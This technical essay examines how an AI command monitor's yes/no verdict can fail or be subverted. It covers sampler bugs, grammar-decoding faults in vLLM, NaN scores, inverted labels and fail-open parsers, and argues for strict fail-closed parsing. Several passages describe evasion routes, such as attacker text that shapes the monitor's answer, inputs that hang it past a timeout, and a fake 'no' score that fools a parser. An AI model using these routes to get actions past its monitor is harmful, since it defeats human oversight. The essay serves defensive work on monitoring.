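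Anthropic's engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the sampling code. Removing it exposed a compiler bug in approximate top-k, a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens. The bug sometimes made the routine return completely wrong results, depending on the batch size, which operations ran before and after the routine, and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and switched to an exact version of the routine.

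A mask does not protect against a dropped top token, and it can make the consequences worse. Suppose an unrestricted monitor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "Yes" 0.3 and "no" 0.1. If the sampler drops "yes", the most likely answer is "Yes", which still marks the command as harmful. If a mask permits only "yes" and "no", the only token left is "no", and the command runs. The output is well formed, so a parser would accept it. In a two-stage monitor like the one in Claude Code, the command would never reach the second stage.

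Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake later in its answer. A monitor that outputs one token cannot do this. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters, but these would not catch a false "no". Its plan to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems is more useful for a monitor. A developer could regularly send the monitor obviously dangerous commands and raise an alarm if it answers "no". These checks should run alongside ordinary traffic, because a bug that depends on batch size may not appear on a test server with little traffic.

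## Does grammar-based decoding guarantee an answer in the grammar?

A single mask is enough when the monitor's answer is one token. For a longer answer, the engine has to compute a new mask at every step. The output is certain to be valid only if every mask is correct, the engine applies all of them, and nothing cuts the answer short. Bhat and colleagues proved that one algorithm computes correct masks, but vLLM sometimes failed to apply its masks in 2026, and no checker can prevent a length limit from ending an answer early.

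### How the decoder works

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the usual loop for enforcing one:

1. The checker updates its state, which records how far the text has got through the grammar.
2. From that state, it computes which tokens can come next.
3. The model scores every token, and the engine masks those that the checker ruled out.
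4. The sampler picks one of the remaining tokens.
5. If this is the end-of-output token, generation stops. Otherwise the engine adds the token to the text and repeats the loop.

Their pseudocode applies the mask by multiplication, which works only if the numbers are probabilities rather than logits.

For a simple grammar, the checker can be a finite-state machine, a program with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. vLLM's introduction to structured decoding credits this approach to Outlines, a library for constrained decoding. For a grammar with nested brackets, such as JSON's, the checker also needs a stack, a list of the brackets that are still open.

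Suppose the grammar permits exactly two strings, "yes" and "no", in lower case and without spaces. The vocabulary contains every single letter, plus "ye", "es", "yes", "no", "not", "Yes", " yes", "The" and the end-of-output token. The checker then needs only a few rules:

| Text so far | Permitted next tokens |
|---|---|
| nothing | "yes", "ye", "y", "no", "n" |
| "y" | "es", "e" |
| "ye" | "s" |
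| "n" | "o" |
| "yes" or "no" | end of output |

The model can produce "yes" with four token sequences, from the single token "yes" to the three tokens "y", "e", "s", and it can produce "no" with two. All six sequences give the consumer one of the two permitted strings.

The checker masks "Yes" and " yes" because the grammar has no capital letters or spaces. Some prompts make these variants much more likely than the plain word. For example, " yes" may be much more likely after a prompt that ends in "Answer:". To accept these variants, a designer has to add them to the grammar and make the consumer treat them the same as "yes".

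The checker needs a separate rule for the end-of-output token. If the checker allowed that token after "y", the model could stop there and the consumer would receive "y". If the checker allowed more letters after "no", the model could add a "t" and produce "not".

When the grammar allows only one next token, as after "ye", the engine can write it without running the model. Guidance, another constrained decoding library, uses this shortcut. On one collection of JSON formats, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 7.4 milliseconds per output token with Guidance and 15.8 without constraints.

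### Sound and complete checkers

Bhat and colleagues define correctness in terms of whether the text so far is viable, meaning that some sequence of further tokens would turn it into a string in the grammar. In the example, "n" is viable, but "not" has no valid continuation.

A checker is sound if it permits only tokens that keep viable text viable, and complete if it permits all such tokens. A checker with both properties follows the first rule below, where w is the text so far, v is the next token and u is any sequence of later tokens, possibly empty. The second rule covers the end-of-output token.

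permit v after w ⇔ there is a u such that w + v + u is in the grammar

permit the end after w ⇔ w is in the grammar

The empty text is viable because the grammar contains at least one string, and each permitted token keeps the text viable. The model can end its answer only when the text is already in the grammar, so these rules guarantee that every answer that reaches the end-of-output token is valid.

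This argument does not depend on probabilities or the model's weights. Even if an attacker replaced the weights so that the model always chose the most damaging permitted token, the output would still be "yes" or "no". The attacker could, however, make it "no" every time.

Completeness is also a safety property for a monitor. A checker that wrongly masked "yes", "ye" and "y" would still be sound, since "no" is in the grammar, but the monitor could then only answer "no" and would let every action pass. A complete checker also never masks the whole vocabulary, because viable text is either already valid, so the end-of-output token is available, or has at least one next token that leads toward a valid string. Masking the whole vocabulary would turn every probability into NaN.

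### Why real checkers make mistakes

Most grammars work with units larger than characters, such as numbers, words and brackets. Bhat and colleagues call these units terminals. A program called a lexer groups the characters into terminals, and a parser then checks whether the terminals come in a valid order.

A token may hold a complete terminal of the grammar ("true"), part of one ("tru") or several at once ("}]"), so the checker has to work out which terminals a token would finish, which it would start and what could still follow.

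Bhat and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar for sums such as "(1+2)+3". After "1", the token "+" ends the number and adds a plus sign, while "2" makes the number longer. The token ")" is valid after "(1", which has an open bracket to close, but not after "1". A token such as ")+" both closes a bracket and starts an operator.

Running the lexer and parser from scratch on every token in the vocabulary would take seconds per step, so engines prepare tables in advance, and these optimizations have introduced errors. According to Bhat and colleagues, earlier tests by Park and colleagues found engines that produced invalid strings, masked valid tokens or never finished preparing a simple grammar. XGrammar failed to compile one of the test grammars, and it looped or crashed during decoding on others.

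A grammar that allows only "yes" and "no" needs none of these optimizations, because it has only six viable texts: the empty text, "y", "ye", "yes", "n" and "no". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a program can try every token after every viable text in 600,000 short string comparisons, which takes about a second at most. A designer can use the resulting list as the checker, or compare it with the masks that a faster engine produces.

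### A machine-checked proof

Bhat and colleagues verified GreatGramma, the algorithm that Park and colleagues proposed after finding those errors. Before generation starts, GreatGramma builds a table. For each pair of lexer state and token, the table lists the terminals that the token would complete, followed by one terminal that could come next.

The algorithm then sorts these short sequences into three groups. In the sums example, a number followed by a plus sign is always acceptable where the parser expects a number, and two numbers in a row are never acceptable. A number followed by a closing bracket depends on whether a bracket is open, so the checker has to look at the stack during generation. It can look up the other two cases in the table, which saves time at each step.

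The Lean proof shows that this checker is sound and complete and that it handles the end-of-output token correctly. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The lexer never produces an empty terminal, and neither the lexer nor the parser has dead ends.
- Every character is also a token, and no token stands for empty text.
- A whitespace character always ends the terminal before it, and the parser ignores whitespace everywhere.

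The algorithm can look only one terminal ahead because of the whitespace assumption, which is that a space or newline can always separate two terminals. Without it, the end of one terminal could merge with the start of the next, and the checker might have to consider infinitely many future sequences. Bhat and colleagues note that the assumption may not hold for languages such as Python and YAML, in which whitespace carries meaning.

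A grammar that permits exactly "yes" and "no" does not satisfy the theorem's condition either, because its parser would have to reject whitespace. The theorem could cover a grammar that allows optional whitespace around either word. The monitor could then answer "yes" followed by a newline, so the consumer would need to strip whitespace before comparing strings. The monitor could also write newlines until it reached its length limit.

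The proof exposed a bug in the published design. For example, a terminal defined by the pattern (ab)\*a matches "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on. The machine that recognizes it starts in state 0, moves to state 1 on "a" and returns to state 0 on "b". The published construction allowed the output to end in state 0 so that the end-of-output token could come first. But the machine is also in state 0 after "ab", when the terminal is unfinished, so the construction wrongly allowed the output to end there too. Bhat and colleagues fixed this by adding a separate start state that the machine cannot return to while reading a terminal.

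This bug would not have affected the words "yes" and "no", because the machine for them never returns to its start state. But the developers had built the faulty design from standard parts specifically to avoid such errors, and no one noticed the bug until someone attempted a proof.

The theorem applies only if the lexer and parser meet its assumptions, so someone has to supply both for each new grammar and prove that they do, as Bhat and colleagues did for a simplified form of JSON. If an engineer writes a grammar that permits "maybe", a correct checker will permit "maybe". One part of the preparation takes exponential time in the verified version because the researchers prioritized a clear proof over speed.

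The theorem covers only the function that decides which tokens to permit, not the code that turns this decision into a mask, the floating-point arithmetic, the sampler or the server. A sampler with the fault found in early versions of PyTorch could still emit a token that the verified checker had ruled out.

### How engines performed in January 2025

Geng and colleagues tested four open-source engines on JSON Schema, a standard language for describing which JSON documents are valid. The official test suite has 45 categories, each covering one feature or a few related ones. Each test case has a schema, documents that an engine should be able to generate, and documents that it should block.

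Geng and colleagues call an engine under-constrained (unsound) if it permits an invalid document and over-constrained (incomplete) if it blocks a valid one. The table shows how many categories had at least one failure of each type.

| Engine | Failed to compile a schema | Over-constrained | Under-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |
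| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |

XGrammar rarely rejected a schema, but it allowed invalid documents in 38 of the 45 categories. The other engines more often stopped with an error. An error is better for a monitor because the developer sees it before relying on the restriction. An engine that allows invalid output can appear to work for months if the model usually follows the format anyway.

The counts do not measure how often a model would produce an invalid answer. They also cover many features that a verdict does not need, such as conditional rules and references between parts of a schema.

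In another test, Geng and colleagues used about 10,000 schemas from real software. On an easy collection from GitHub, XGrammar accepted 91% of the schemas and produced valid output for 87% of those it accepted. OpenAI's service accepted only 30% but produced valid output for 97% of those. Without constraints, a small Llama model produced valid output for 65% of the schemas in the collection.

These results come from one output per schema, so a valid output does not show that the engine would have blocked an invalid one. The failures also include timeouts. Outlines often took 40 seconds to 10 minutes to process features such as lists of permitted values, which a designer would use to limit a JSON field to "yes" and "no".

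These counts are nearly two years old, so they don't show how the current versions compare. vLLM's source code from June 2026 still offered XGrammar, Guidance and Outlines, and a fourth engine, lm-format-enforcer. According to the release notes for *v0.29.0*, vLLM now rejects certain unsupported schemas that combine a text pattern with a length limit. The developer then sees an error instead of relying on a format that the engine cannot enforce.

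### When the server skips the grammar

Even a correct checker has no effect on tokens that the server never sends to it. vLLM skipped the checker for some tokens when developers combined grammars with reasoning models and speculative decoding.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a fast method, often a smaller "draft" model, propose several tokens. The main model evaluates them all in one pass, keeps the ones it accepts and adds one more. Chislett (2025) extended vLLM's speculative decoding to work with grammars, and the project merged the change on April 30. vLLM prepares a mask for each proposed position and one for the extra token by moving the checker forward through the proposed tokens, then returning it to where it was.

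With a reasoning model, vLLM normally leaves the reasoning unconstrained and applies the grammar once the model writes a marker that ends the reasoning. The fault appeared when this marker fell in the middle of a batch of speculated tokens. The server treated the whole batch as reasoning, so it did not check the tokens after the marker against the grammar.

In a monitor, for example, a batch might contain the last word of the reasoning, the marker, "The", " command" and " looks". The consumer would receive the last three tokens as the start of the answer, even though the grammar permits only "yes" or "no".

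sfbemerk (2026), in *[Bugfix] Grammar ignored when reasoning ends within speculated tokens*, showed how to reproduce the fault. The test used Qwen3-8B as its own draft model so that it would accept most of the proposed tokens. The request set JSON as the output format, but the prompt asked for JSON inside a Markdown code block. Without the fix, the answer included the code block's backticks and was not valid JSON. With the fix, it contained only the JSON object.

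In this test, the prompt determined the form of the invalid text. An attacker who can write part of a monitor's input might also control that form by inserting instructions about how to begin the answer, although the batch would still have to end in the right place.

A related fault could disable the grammar for the whole answer. oneraghavan (2026), in *[Bugfix] Fix reasoning end token missed by should_advance under async scheduling*, traced it to vLLM's asynchronous scheduling, in which the server can schedule the next step before the graphics processor has finished the current one and reserves places for tokens that do not exist yet. The server included these places when calculating where the newest tokens began, so it could start searching for the end-of-reasoning marker too late. In one production case, the marker was at position 5,974 and the search began at 5,975. The server missed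 the marker, treated the model as still reasoning and never applied the JSON grammar.

oneraghavan proposed giving the new tokens directly to the function that looks for the marker. Another developer pointed out that this would apply the grammar only from the next step, after some answer tokens had already got through. It could also leave the checker out of step with the text. If the unchecked batch already contained the opening brace of a JSON object, the checker would still expect one, and the answer would begin with two.

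For a monitor with a two-word grammar, the same mismatch could produce "yesno". The model would write "yes" in the unchecked batch, and the checker, still in its starting state, would then require another "yes" or "no". A program that looked for "no" anywhere in the answer would allow the action.

### When the grammar rejects a token

The boundary between reasoning and answer also caused the opposite error, in which the server stopped a request because the grammar had rejected its tokens. Several users reported this in June 2026 in *The latest community version appears to be buggy*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum.

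In one log from a Qwen3.6 model, the last of four rejected tokens is number 248069, which according to oneraghavan is the end-of-reasoning marker in a Qwen model. The server had probably checked reasoning text against the grammar for the answer. One user stopped the errors by turning off speculative decoding.

A contributor to vLLM suggested a different setting that turned off strict enforcement for tool calls. The original poster later reported fewer problems overall but many invalid answers. Four answers in six tests of structured output were not valid JSON. The contributor explained that the setting disables all guidance of the output, so a requested format "essentially become[s] a no-op".

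Someone trying to get a failing service running again may change a setting that silently removes the restriction on the monitor's output. This is a serious risk because most answers may still look correct, since the prompt asks for "yes" or "no" and the model usually complies.

A rejected token can also leave the consumer with no response. In *tool_choice*, a report posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user ran GLM-5.2 on vLLM 0.24.0 and required the model to call a tool. A simple request ended with a server error after the grammar rejected a token. A request with four tools and no limit on answer length hung indefinitely.

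If a monitor's request hangs, the agent's action should stay on hold. The consumer needs a deadline after which it treats the missing verdict as "yes". If the developers let the agent continue after a timeout, an input that hangs the monitor would be enough to get a dangerous command through.

### What vLLM has fixed

Developers proposed at least five changes to fix the faults at the end of reasoning. sfbemerk's first attempt was closed without being merged. A broader proposal, #36138, would split each batch of speculated tokens at the end-of-reasoning marker and apply masks only to the positions after it.

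liuyanyi, in *[Bugfix] Validate post-reasoning structured output tokens in spec decode*, proposed a narrower solution in April 2026. It would check the tokens after the marker just before the server adds them to the answer and discard any that the grammar rejects. liuyanyi made the check optional and left it off by default, partly because generation slowed considerably with a custom marker of several tokens. The proposal was still open in early June.

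oneraghavan withdrew the May proposal in favor of #43424, which also checks tokens after the marker before the server commits them. vLLM's source code from mid-June still used the arithmetic that oneraghavan had identified as the cause of the missed marker.

The notes for *v0.29.0*, a later release, list several related fixes. One removes false grammar errors after reasoning ends in speculated tokens. Another corrects how XGrammar stops when the server handles several requests together. A third limits the search for the end-of-reasoning marker to the current conversation turn. The notes don't list #36138 or #43424, though an earlier release may have included one of them or solved the problem differently.

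The notes therefore do not show that every token after the marker now goes through the checker. In the same release, a new version of the code that runs models became the default for all of them, so results from an older release may no longer apply. A developer who needs this combination should repeat sfbemerk's test on the exact version, model and settings in use, with a prompt that asks for something other than the permitted verdicts.

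### Missing and truncated verdicts

A sound and complete checker ensures that a valid ending is always available, but the model may never choose it. Suppose the grammar requires a verdict and a free-text reason. A hostile or malfunctioning model could keep adding valid words to the reason until it reached a length limit, and the consumer would receive only the beginning of a valid answer.

With the exact two-word grammar, an answer takes at most three tokens plus the end-of-output token, so it cannot run on. But if the designer sets the limit to one token, as a logit bias requires, a grammar-based monitor may output only "y" or "ye". If the two words are "harmful" and "harmless", both may begin with the token "harm", and a consumer cannot tell which answer was cut off.

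A minimum length can also conflict with the grammar. If a developer asks for at least five tokens, the server has to prevent the model from ending after "yes", even though the grammar permits nothing except the end. According to the notes for v0.29.0, vLLM now stops when the grammar is complete, even if the developer has set a minimum. In vLLM's June code, once the grammar is complete, the server fills the mask with −1, which permits every token. The guarantee therefore depends on other code to end the answer at the right moment.

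Reasoning can use up the whole length limit before the verdict begins. In *thinking_token_budget silently ignored*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user described this problem with a Qwen3.5 model that extracted data from scanned documents. On some dense pages, the model reasoned in long loops and never reached the JSON answer. The user tried to cap the reasoning with a separate setting, which vLLM accepted but ignored. A long, complicated command might cause the same problem in a monitor, and an attacker could write one for that purpose.

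Whether a grammar can prevent refusals depends on who runs the model. On a developer's own server, a refusal is ordinary text, so the mask blocks it and the model must output a verdict. A commercial provider can replace the answer with a refusal outside the decoding loop, as Anthropic's guide describes, and the grammar does not constrain that refusal.

The engine may fail to compile the grammar before the model writes anything, leaving the request without a verdict. According to vLLM's release notes, before release 0.26.0 such a failure could also crash the engine. A crash would have stopped verdicts for other requests too.

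A grammar may also cover only part of the output by design, as when it constrains a monitor's verdict but not its reasoning. Red Hat (2025) describes another case, a vLLM feature called structural tags, which lets a model write freely, switch to a fixed format for a tool call and then return to free text. The unconstrained text can contain anything, including text copied from the monitor's input, so the consumer should receive only the verdict.

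### What a fixed two-token choice avoids

A designer can avoid most of these problems by permitting exactly two tokens, each a whole word, and limiting the answer to one token. The mask is then the same for every request, so the checker needs no lexer, parser or stack and has no state that could get out of step with the text. Because the answer is a single whole-word token, the monitor cannot output half a word, continue past the verdict or loop, and it does not need an end-of-output token. A speculated batch cannot add extra text either.

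In vLLM's June code, a grammar with two one-token answers does not always guarantee one of those answers, because vLLM checks whether reasoning has ended before applying the grammar. If the operator has configured the server for a reasoning model and the prompt does not already contain the end-of-reasoning marker, the first token is unconstrained by default. With a limit of one token, that token would be the whole answer. vLLM's list of allowed tokens avoids this check because the sampler applies the list directly.

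A monitor that can output only these two tokens cannot reason before it answers or explain its verdict. A designer who wants reasoning can split the work into two requests. In the first, the monitor reasons freely. The developer's code then adds that reasoning to a second request, which permits only the two tokens. The mask applies from the first token of the second request, so the server does not have to detect where the reasoning ends. If the reasoning runs too long, the code can cut it off and still ask for a verdict.

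The remaining assumptions are the few given earlier for the branch monitor, and they are much easier to check than a parser. Server errors, timeouts and a provider's refusals can still leave the consumer without a verdict.

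## Is a classifier head or a strict parser safer than masking?

A classifier head has no sampler that could pick a stray token, but the code that reads its scores can still let a dangerous action through. A strict parser gives a stronger guarantee because it limits what the consumer can receive, whatever the model, sampler or grammar engine does. Designers can also add a parser after any of the other methods.

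### A head with two outputs

A language model condenses its input into a long list of numbers, the last hidden vector h. Its final layer then multiplies h by a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A classifier head uses a table W with only two rows, adds a constant to each result and picks the class with the larger score:

scores = Wh + b

The guard model in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) ends in a layer of this form. W has size 2 × d, where d is the number of entries in the vector, and a softmax turns the two scores into probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe".

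For a small example, let h be (2, −1, 1), the "yes" row (1, 0, 2), the "no" row (1, −1, 0) and b zero:

yes: 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 + 1 × 2 = 4

no: 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) + 1 × 0 = 3

"Yes" wins with a probability of 0.731, the same as in the masked toy vocabulary.

A classifier head chooses between two fixed labels instead of generating a token. Its weight matrix W has no row for "The", so it cannot give that answer, whereas a mask has to remove about 100,000 alternatives on every request. The head also produces its scores in one step, so the verdict cannot stop halfway or run on.

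A general language model can work from written instructions, but someone has to train a classifier head's two rows on labeled examples. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) trains its main guard this way, on verdicts alone, and compares it with language models that write the verdict as text.

### Reading two logits without sampling

A designer can get most of these benefits from an ordinary language model. The program runs the model once, reads the logits for "yes" and "no" at the position where the answer would begin, and ignores the rest. It never samples, so the model produces no text.

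A classifier head can take its two rows from the model's own vocabulary table. A softmax over their two scores gives exactly the probabilities that a minus-infinity mask would give, and at temperature zero both methods return the same verdict, apart from ties and rounding. The head compares the two scores instead of sampling a token.

Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes ShieldGemma 2, which checks images, as a generative model designed to run "in scoring mode" and return the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Google's sample code for an earlier text version looks up the two tokens in the vocabulary, takes their logits at the last position and applies a softmax. The prompt also asks the model to explain its answer step by step, but the code computes the score before the model could generate any explanation.

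A program that reads the wrong logit gets a number rather than an error, because every token has a logit at every position. The program might look up " Yes" with a leading space when the model would answer "Yes", or it might read the wrong position. When a server processes several inputs together, it pads the shorter ones with filler tokens, and if the filler comes at the end, the last position in those inputs is no longer where the answer would start.

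*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) describes two useful precautions. The researchers confirmed that their labels, "U" for unsafe and "S" for safe, were each a single token in every model they tested. They also saved the probability of the two labels under the full vocabulary, which can reveal that the model was about to write something else.

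### How current guard models return a verdict

Developers of guard models, which are monitors trained to detect harmful content, use all of these designs. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), one version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard writes its label as text, and another, which checks text as it streams, uses two classification heads. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which looks for attacks in prompts, is a classifier that outputs only the label "benign" or "malicious", according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

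*PGuard* (November 2026) places a classifier head inside SGLang, an engine for running language models. The head reads the main model's hidden vectors and outputs risk scores alongside the generated tokens. To save time, an operator can have it classify only once every few tokens. A flag interrupts the text only if the application is configured that way; otherwise, it just produces a report.

IBM's Granite Guardian writes "yes" or "no" between two score tags, with or without reasoning first. *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, IBM's model card from April 2026, says that a fixed instruction at the end of the prompt "ensures" a yes-or-no output. The instruction is only text, and IBM's sample code sets the temperature and a length limit but no mask or grammar, so the format depends on the model's training. The card warns that departures from the template and adversarial attacks may cause unexpected outputs.

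### When the score is not a number

A classifier head or a pair of logits gives the consumer a score to compare with a threshold. Under the obvious rule, "hold the action if the score is above 0.5", a monitor whose computation fails and returns NaN lets the action pass, because any greater-than comparison with NaN is false.

Reversing the test fixes this. If the rule is "let the action pass if the score is below 0.5", the comparison is also false for NaN, so the action stays on hold. The two rules look equivalent, and for ordinary numbers they differ only at exactly 0.5, so a programmer tidying up the code could easily swap one for the other.

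The reversed test still accepts some values that should never occur. JavaScript's standard function for writing JSON replaces NaN with null, and JavaScript treats null as 0 in a comparison, so a NaN sent between two programs this way is read as a perfect safety score. The stricter rule in the last column of the table lets the action pass only if the score is a number that is at least 0 and below 0.5.

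| Score received | Hold if above 0.5 | Pass if below 0.5 | Pass if a number from 0 to below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | held | held | held |
| 0.2 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.5 | passes | held | held |
| NaN | passes | held | held |
| −3 | passes | passes | held |
| null, in JavaScript | passes | passes | held |

Published guards compare scores with thresholds in both directions. The open-source library any-guardrail, from Mozilla.ai, gives many guard models a common interface, in which a result marked "valid" may pass. Its code for *Duo Guard*, which has a classifier head, flags each category whose probability is above a threshold and marks the text valid if there are no flags. If every probability were NaN, nothing would be flagged and the text would pass. The library's page on *ShieldGemma* gives the opposite rule, that a prompt is valid if its score is below the threshold, so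 a prompt with a NaN score would be held.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla text, refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43, sends it for review if the model's uncertainty is at least 0.45, and allows it otherwise. If the probabilities were NaN, both comparisons would be false, and a program that followed the rule literally would allow the prompt without review.

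NaN scores have occurred in practice. A user of ShieldGemma 2 got NaN for both "Yes" and "No" on two of its three default policies, while the third returned normal values. Google replied that the likely cause was a known bug in an older version of Transformers, the library that ran the model, and recommended updating it. A rule that holds an image only if its score is above a threshold would have passed that image on the two policies that returned NaN.

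In *Suggestion*, WillBankes reported that an earlier ShieldGemma model produced NaN logits on padded inputs, and that switching from bf16 to fp16 stopped them. Google ran the code and could not reproduce the fault. A fault like this may depend on the hardware, the library version or the other inputs in the batch, so a developer's tests can easily miss it.

Taking the larger of two scores does not avoid the problem. A simple loop that looks for the larger score starts at position 0 and stays there if both scores are NaN. In Llama Prompt Guard 2, position 0 is "benign", and any-guardrail accepts a prompt whenever the winning position is not 1, according to its page on *Prompt Guard 2*. The program should check that both scores are finite before comparing them.

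### When the labels are the wrong way round

A classifier head returns a position, and other code has to know what that position means. If one developer trains the head with "harmful" at position 1 and another writes the code that reads its output to expect "harmful" at position 0, every verdict is inverted, so the monitor holds harmless actions and lets dangerous ones through. Improving the monitor's accuracy then increases the share of dangerous actions that pass.

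Published models do not always make clear what each output class means. According to any-guardrail's page, the files for Prompt Guard 2 name the two classes only "LABEL_0" and "LABEL_1". In the ShieldGemma 2 thread, one user listed the three policies as pornographic, dangerous and violent content. Another thought the order was dangerous, sexual and violent, but was unsure and suggested testing the model with an image of each kind.

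Word labels are clearer than output positions, but their meaning can also be reversed. Granite Guardian answers "yes" when the text meets a criterion, whether that criterion describes something good or bad. The library counts text as valid when the answer is "no", so its page on *GraniteGuardian* tells developers to phrase criteria as violations.

In one of IBM's own examples, the model is asked whether each line of a poem starts with a capital letter, and it correctly answers "no" because the fourth line does not. A program that treats "no" as permission would accept the poem because it broke the rule. A monitoring system could make the same mistake with a criterion such as "The command affects only the user's own files".

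Inversion is easy to detect because it affects every verdict. When the monitor starts, the consumer can send it one obviously dangerous command and one obviously harmless one, and refuse to run if either answer is wrong. A developer should repeat this check for each criterion and after every model change.

### Passing only on an exact "no"

A strict parser accepts one string as permission and treats everything else as a reason to hold the action. If r is whatever came back from the monitor, the verdict V is:

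V(r) = "no" if r is exactly "no"

V(r) = "yes" in every other case

This is a total function, meaning that it has a value for every possible input. The input can be a full sentence, half a word, a refusal, NaN, an error message or nothing at all. V still has only two possible values, so the consumer cannot receive a third. In Python, the parser could look like this:

```
verdict = "yes"
try:
    if ask_monitor(action, timeout=10) == "no":
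        verdict = "no"
except Exception:
    pass
```

The program starts from "yes" and changes the verdict only after an exact match. If the monitor's server returns an error or a request hangs past the time limit, the verdict remains "yes". The action should also stay on hold if the whole program crashes, so the agent must have no way to run a command without a verdict from this code.

A strict parser's guarantee does not depend on the model's weights, the mask or the sampler. The designer still has to trust the parser's few lines of code, the timeout, the programming language and the connection to the agent's tools. A reviewer can read the parser in a minute, whereas a grammar engine has thousands of lines. But the parser cannot detect a false "no", such as one that Anthropic's dropped-token bug could cause.

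any-guardrail includes a parser of this kind for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy and then ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". According to the library's page on *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the text is valid only on "SAFE", and the guard "fails closed" if the parser finds no verdict.

The same library uses the opposite rule for Meta's Llama Guard 3, which answers "safe" or "unsafe". According to the library's *Llama Guard* page, the text is invalid if the answer contains "unsafe" and valid otherwise. Under that rule, the text would be treated as valid if the answer were empty, a refusal or cut off after "un".

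IBM's sample parser for Granite Guardian 4.1 returns Python's empty value, None, if it finds no score tags. This is safe only if the code that calls the parser treats None as "yes". The parser also deletes the model's reasoning before looking for a score, but only if the reasoning has a closing tag. An attacker could exploit this by putting a fake "no" score in the monitored text. If the model quoted that score while reasoning and reached its length limit before writing the closing tag, the parser would find the fake score and return "no".

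The sample code for an earlier version, IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*, calculates a probability of risk as well as a label. It looks for "Yes" and "No" among the 20 most likely tokens at each position and starts both totals at 10⁻⁵⁰ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If it finds neither word, the totals are equal and the probability is exactly 0.5. A system that holds an action only when the score is above 0.5 would let this one pass, although the code labels the same answer "Failed".

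Each of these parsers searches a longer text for a verdict. A developer can avoid the search by asking for the verdict in a separate request and comparing the whole reply with "no". If the comparison needs some tolerance, for instance because the model often adds a newline, the developer should list each accepted string.

### An old rule in computer security

The principle behind the strict parser is "fail-safe defaults", which means that a system should refuse access unless specific conditions permit it, rather than grant access unless there is a reason to refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for controlling access to stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and credited it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965.

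They argue that if a system requires explicit permission, a programming error tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person complains. If the system instead grants access unless it finds a reason to refuse, an error tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice during normal use. Similarly, a developer would quickly discover a strict parser that never accepted "no", because the agent could not do anything, but a consumer that ignored every NaN could run for years before anyone noticed the error.

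"Fail-safe" has since acquired a second, nearly opposite meaning. The *Quickstart* for OpenAI Guardrails, a software package that adds checks to language model calls, uses "Fail-Safe Mode" as the name of the default setting. In this mode, if a check fails to run, for example because of an invalid model name, it reports that it found no problem and the request continues. A stricter option, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error instead. A designer who reads "fail-safe" in a product's documentation should check whether a failure lets the action proceed or puts it on hold.

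### The cost of holding by default

A strict parser turns every fault in the monitor into a held action. If one request in 1,000 times out or returns malformed output, an agent that takes 200 actions in a session has an 18% chance of at least one unnecessary hold. If the monitor's server goes down, every agent that depends on it stops.

An attacker can exploit this by putting text on a web page that makes the monitor reason until it reaches its length limit. As long as that page remains in the agent's history, the parser may hold every action. Saltzer and Schroeder count "unauthorized denial of use" among the three kinds of security violation, alongside reading and changing information without permission. Blocking the agent is usually the better outcome when a command could delete a company's data, but it may not be when the agent keeps a hospital system running.

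Designers can make holds less disruptive without weakening the rule. The software can retry once after a timeout or a malformed reply, but it should never retry after a valid "yes", since a second check might let a dangerous command through. It can show held actions to a person, and it should log why it held each one so that operators can tell an outage from many dangerous commands. Without these measures, frequent holds may lead someone to turn the monitor off or change a setting that quietly disables it, as happened with vLLM's grammar.

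### The methods compared

In the table, a "confused" model is one that would have written something other than a verdict if it had been free to.

| Method | What is impossible | What the designer must trust | What an observer sees when the model is confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit bias | Nothing, in exact arithmetic | The size of the bias, the temperature, the server | Almost always an ordinary "yes" or "no" |
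| Mask | A forbidden token with positive probability | The allowed list, the masking code, the sampler | An ordinary "yes" or "no" |
| Grammar | A completed answer outside the grammar | The checker, a mask at every step, the sampler | A valid answer, or one cut short |
| Classifier head | A third class | The label order, the handling of NaN, the threshold | An ordinary score |
| Reading two logits | A third class | The choice of tokens and position, and everything listed for the head | An ordinary score, unless the software also records the other tokens |
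| Strict parser | A third value reaching the consumer | A few lines of code, the timeout, the link to the agent's tools | The original text in the log, and a held action |

The last column gives a reason not to add a mask by default. If a monitor without a mask replies "I cannot tell whether the user agreed to this", a strict parser holds the action. With a mask, the same model has to choose one of the two words, and if it chooses "no", the parser lets the action pass. A mask produces fewer unnecessary holds but removes evidence of uncertainty that the parser could have used.

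### Trusting the hardware

All six methods assume the computer executes instructions correctly. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of errors in graphics processors, uses the term silent data corruption for hardware faults that produce wrong results without warning. Such faults are rare on any one chip, but they matter in clusters of many thousands of chips.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis by Meta that found silent corruption on about one in 1,000 of its machines. The paper also reports that such an event can be expected every one to two weeks in a large training run. If a trillion verdicts a year were spread evenly over machines like Meta's, about a billion would come from affected machines. Most of those verdicts would probably be correct, since a faulty chip may make errors only on certain calculations.

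The training figure suggests a much lower rate. If it refers to a run on 16,000 processors with one event every ten days, and a monitor returns 100 verdicts a second on each processor, there would be about one event per 1.4 trillion verdicts. Not every event would change a verdict. Both estimates are rough, but even the lower one is far higher than the chance of a stray token after a bias of −100.

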